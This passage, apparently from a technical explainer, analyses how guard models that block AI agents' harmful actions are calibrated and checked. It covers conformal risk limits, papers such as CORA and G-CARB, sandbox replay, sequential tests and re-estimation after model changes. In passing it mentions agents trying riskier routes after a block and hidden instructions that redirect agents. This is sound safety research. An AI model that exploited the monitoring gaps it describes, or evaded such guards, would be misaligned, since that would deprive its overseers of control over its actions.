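(harmful cases that would run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

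where α is the limit. The method treats the next case as a random draw from the full set of n + 1, so its expected loss is the average loss of the set. Nobody knows the next case's label yet, so the formula counts it as a harm that gets through.

Even if no labelled harm would get through, the left side is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled cases. If one would get through, the team needs at least 19,999.

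Meeting this limit may achieve very little, because if 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, letting every action run already meets it on average. A random sample of 9,999 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the method lets every action run. Reducing the rate of harm to 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 labelled actions. About ten of those would be harmful, and with only 99,999 the threshold would have to stop all ten.

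*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate phones. A guard model scores each tap or keystroke. When an action is stopped, a second model decides whether to abort it, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. One test used 1,075 calibration cases and a limit of 5%. That many cases could not support a limit below 1 in 1,076.

Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the guard model stops. If the guard model stops half of them, the limit allows an average of 2% of the actions that run to be harmful.

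*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) counts whole runs instead of actions. A run counts as harmful if any harm occurred before the guard stopped it. The paper compares this method with limiting the harmful share of steps, on tasks containing hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. At three of the four limits reported, the step-based method let through as many harmful runs as using no guard, because one harmful step is only a small share of a long run. The run-based method kept average harm below its limits, but at strict limits it stopped almost every run.

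The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Exchangeability:** future cases must resemble the calibration cases, as if someone had shuffled them together. Distribution shift and added red-team cases both break this.
- **Fixed scores and correct labels:** the team must settle the scoring rule and the definition of harm before calibration.
- **A loss that moves in one direction:** a stricter threshold must never increase harm. An agent that reacts to a block by trying a riskier route could violate this.

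Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the last assumption fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, in which the excess over the limit shrinks like √(log m / n) for m candidate thresholds and n cases. Ignoring constant factors, reducing that excess to 1 in 10,000 with 100 thresholds would take about 460 million cases.

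Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over repeated calibrations and future cases. A team may draw an unlucky calibration sample and therefore set a threshold that lets through more harm than the limit.

### Comparing an output with abstaining

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Before it releases an output, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the output if

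log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is now a threshold on the log-odds scale. The proposal mainly concerns predictions, but the rule could also cover actions if there is a safe default to fall back on.

Comparing an output with abstention avoids blaming the output for harm that would have happened anyway. However, a difference in log-odds measures the relative increase in risk. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 1% to 9.2%, although the second adds about 900 times as much probability. A team that wants to minimise expected losses should use the difference between the probabilities.

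The main theorem is about training. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, and it bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem assumes that C is finite. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but they do not prove it, and they acknowledge that neither can be computed in practice.

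The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian estimate from the training data, so it doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from that data. It separately assumes that the guardrail would be safe if the predictor matched this ideal estimate. That assumption is needed because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

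For rare harm, the paper's most important assumption is that the predictor's estimates approach the ideal ones on almost all queries as training continues. The paper measures the gap as an absolute difference, so an error of 1 in 1,000 would look small even though it is 50 times the threshold of 1 in 50,000. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that small probabilities are calibrated at any particular stage of training.

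### Learning about actions that never ran

A guard model removes much of the evidence needed to check it. In the running example, it blocks 90 of the 100 harmful actions, so only ten run. A team that refits its forecasts using only the actions that run would put the base rate at 1 in 99,000 and might relax the guard model. Counting every blocked action as harmful would overstate the rate, because 9,999 of them are false alarms. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that a wrong score may never be corrected if the system blocks the action that would have exposed the error.

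When decisions are harmless, a common remedy is to run some rejected actions at random. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) simulated this for agents deciding which calls were worth making, and predictions tended to improve as more of the skipped calls ran. In the running example, executing 1,000 blocked actions would cause about nine harms and cost about $446,000, while having people review them at $5 each would cost $5,000. The people harmed would also not have agreed to be part of the experiment.

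Sandbox replay, described earlier for near misses, provides outcomes without real damage if the team saves the state of the system before each blocked action. Zhao and colleagues used saved states for a related question, which was how often agents do harm if they can try again after a refusal. They studied two guards with different thresholds:

| Source of estimate | Harmful runs, guard 1 | Harmful runs, guard 2 |
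|---|---|---|
| 7,200 logged runs alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The reruns came within a percentage point of the live results, which is good accuracy for harm this common but may not be enough for rare harm. If a guard model blocks 1% of actions, an error of one percentage point in the replayed outcomes of those actions shifts the estimated overall harm rate by 1 in 10,000, and more replays can't remove that error. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues check their replays by switching off randomness and confirming that a restored run repeats the original.

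The saved state also has to include what earlier agents left behind. In the two-agent test by Zhao and colleagues, the harm rate was 11.5% in the live test. Starting the second agent from the saved workspace gave a rate of about 11.9%, while starting it in a clean workspace gave 17.8%.

Random audits cover actions that a sandbox can't reproduce, such as a message to a customer. People label a random sample of blocked and allowed actions, and for each blocked action they judge what it would have done. The simplest way to guard against bias is to audit at a rate that doesn't depend on the guard model's scores. If the team samples surprising cases more often, it must again weight each case by the inverse of its sampling probability, as *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) does.

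### Checking the forecast as data arrive

The forecast tests described earlier fix the number of actions in advance. If a team repeats such a test every day, its chance of rejecting a correct forecast grows. Sequential tests limit that chance no matter how many times the team checks.

One such test keeps a running score E that starts at 1. To test a forecast rate p₀ against a rate r times higher, after n actions and k harms,

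E ≈ r^k × e^(−(r − 1) × n × p₀)

With a forecast of 1 in 10,000 and r = 2, each harm doubles the score E, and every 10,000 actions divide it by about 2.7. The team rejects the forecast if E reaches 20. If the forecast is right, E's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound is called Ville's inequality, and *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) also relies on it.

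The freedom to look at any time costs a few extra harms:

| Actions | Harms forecast | Harms needed to reject, single planned test | Harms needed to reject, sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

If the true rate is double the forecast, the sequential test takes between 78,000 and 96,000 actions on average to reject it.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses such a score to withdraw a deployed system's approval. The score averages over possible harm rates above the forecast, spaced evenly up to 100%. For a forecast of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those rates would be below ten times the forecast, so the test would be slow to detect a doubling of the harm rate. Using multiples of the forecast, such as 2, 5 and 10 times, would work better for rare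 harm.

The outcomes need not be independent, but when the system is working as expected, the probability of harm at each step, given everything before it, must not exceed the forecast. Bursts of harmful commands violate this condition. Five harmful commands from one misread instruction would multiply E by 32 and lead the team to reject the forecast at once, so the team should count harmful tasks instead of harmful commands.

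General-purpose intervals are much less sensitive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one that stays valid when the data are checked repeatedly, but after a million actions its 95% margin is still about 0.18 percentage points, or 18 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Updating the base rate

A team can combine its forecast with new labels from randomly chosen actions by using the forecast as the prior in the earlier formula. The number of actions the forecast counts as should depend on how wrong such forecasts usually are. OpenAI's forecasts from deployment simulation were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a forecast that accurate carries as much information as about three observed harms, or 30,000 labeled actions at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

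Suppose the team then labels 20,000 actions and finds six harms. The forecast counts as three harms in 30,000 actions, so the combined estimate is 9 in 50,000, or about 1 in 5,600. If the team had counted the forecast as a million actions because the simulation was that large, the estimate would be about 1 in 9,600, barely different from the forecast's 1 in 10,000.

Labels should also lose weight as they age. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* multiplies past counts by 0.95 with each new batch, so the total weight levels off at the equivalent of about 20 full batches. With 5,000 labels per batch and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimate would draw on a weighted total of about ten harms. Discounting faster would detect changes sooner but leave fewer harms to estimate from.

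### When a change voids old estimates

Gradual discounting is too slow when the agent itself changes. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged runs with the original model and with a new one, using the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced every run and the new model reproduced none, so the old logs alone were not enough to determine the new model's rate of harm.

| Change | What to discard | What remains useful |
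|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Base rate, elicitation probabilities and the guard model's error rates | The old base rate, with a small weight |
| New guard model | Its error rates and the conversion of its scores | Labelled actions, once the new model has scored them |
| New tool | Estimates for tasks that use it | Estimates for other tasks, if a sample shows the agent's behaviour there is unchanged |
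| Stricter threshold | The old rate of harm that gets through | Logs, if a block ends the run |
| Looser threshold | The old rate of harm that gets through | Logs up to the first action that would now run, with replays or audits for the rest |

Logs need enough detail to support these calculations. When Zhao and colleagues removed the record of which step caused harm, the lowest harm rate they could guarantee for a stricter guard rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, because they could no longer tell whether the harm came before the stop.

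Changing the agent's instructions can also invalidate an estimate. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about the guard, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than predicted from logs of agents that had not been told about it.

A sequential test also has to start again after a major change. Khosravi and Huo warn that a test calibrated on an earlier version of a model and its scores does not carry over to the updated one. Their method treats a threshold as unsafe until there is enough evidence that it is safe. With a harm limit of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance of error, collecting that evidence would take at least 30,000 released actions with no harm. A team that updates its agent every week may never collect that many labels for one version.
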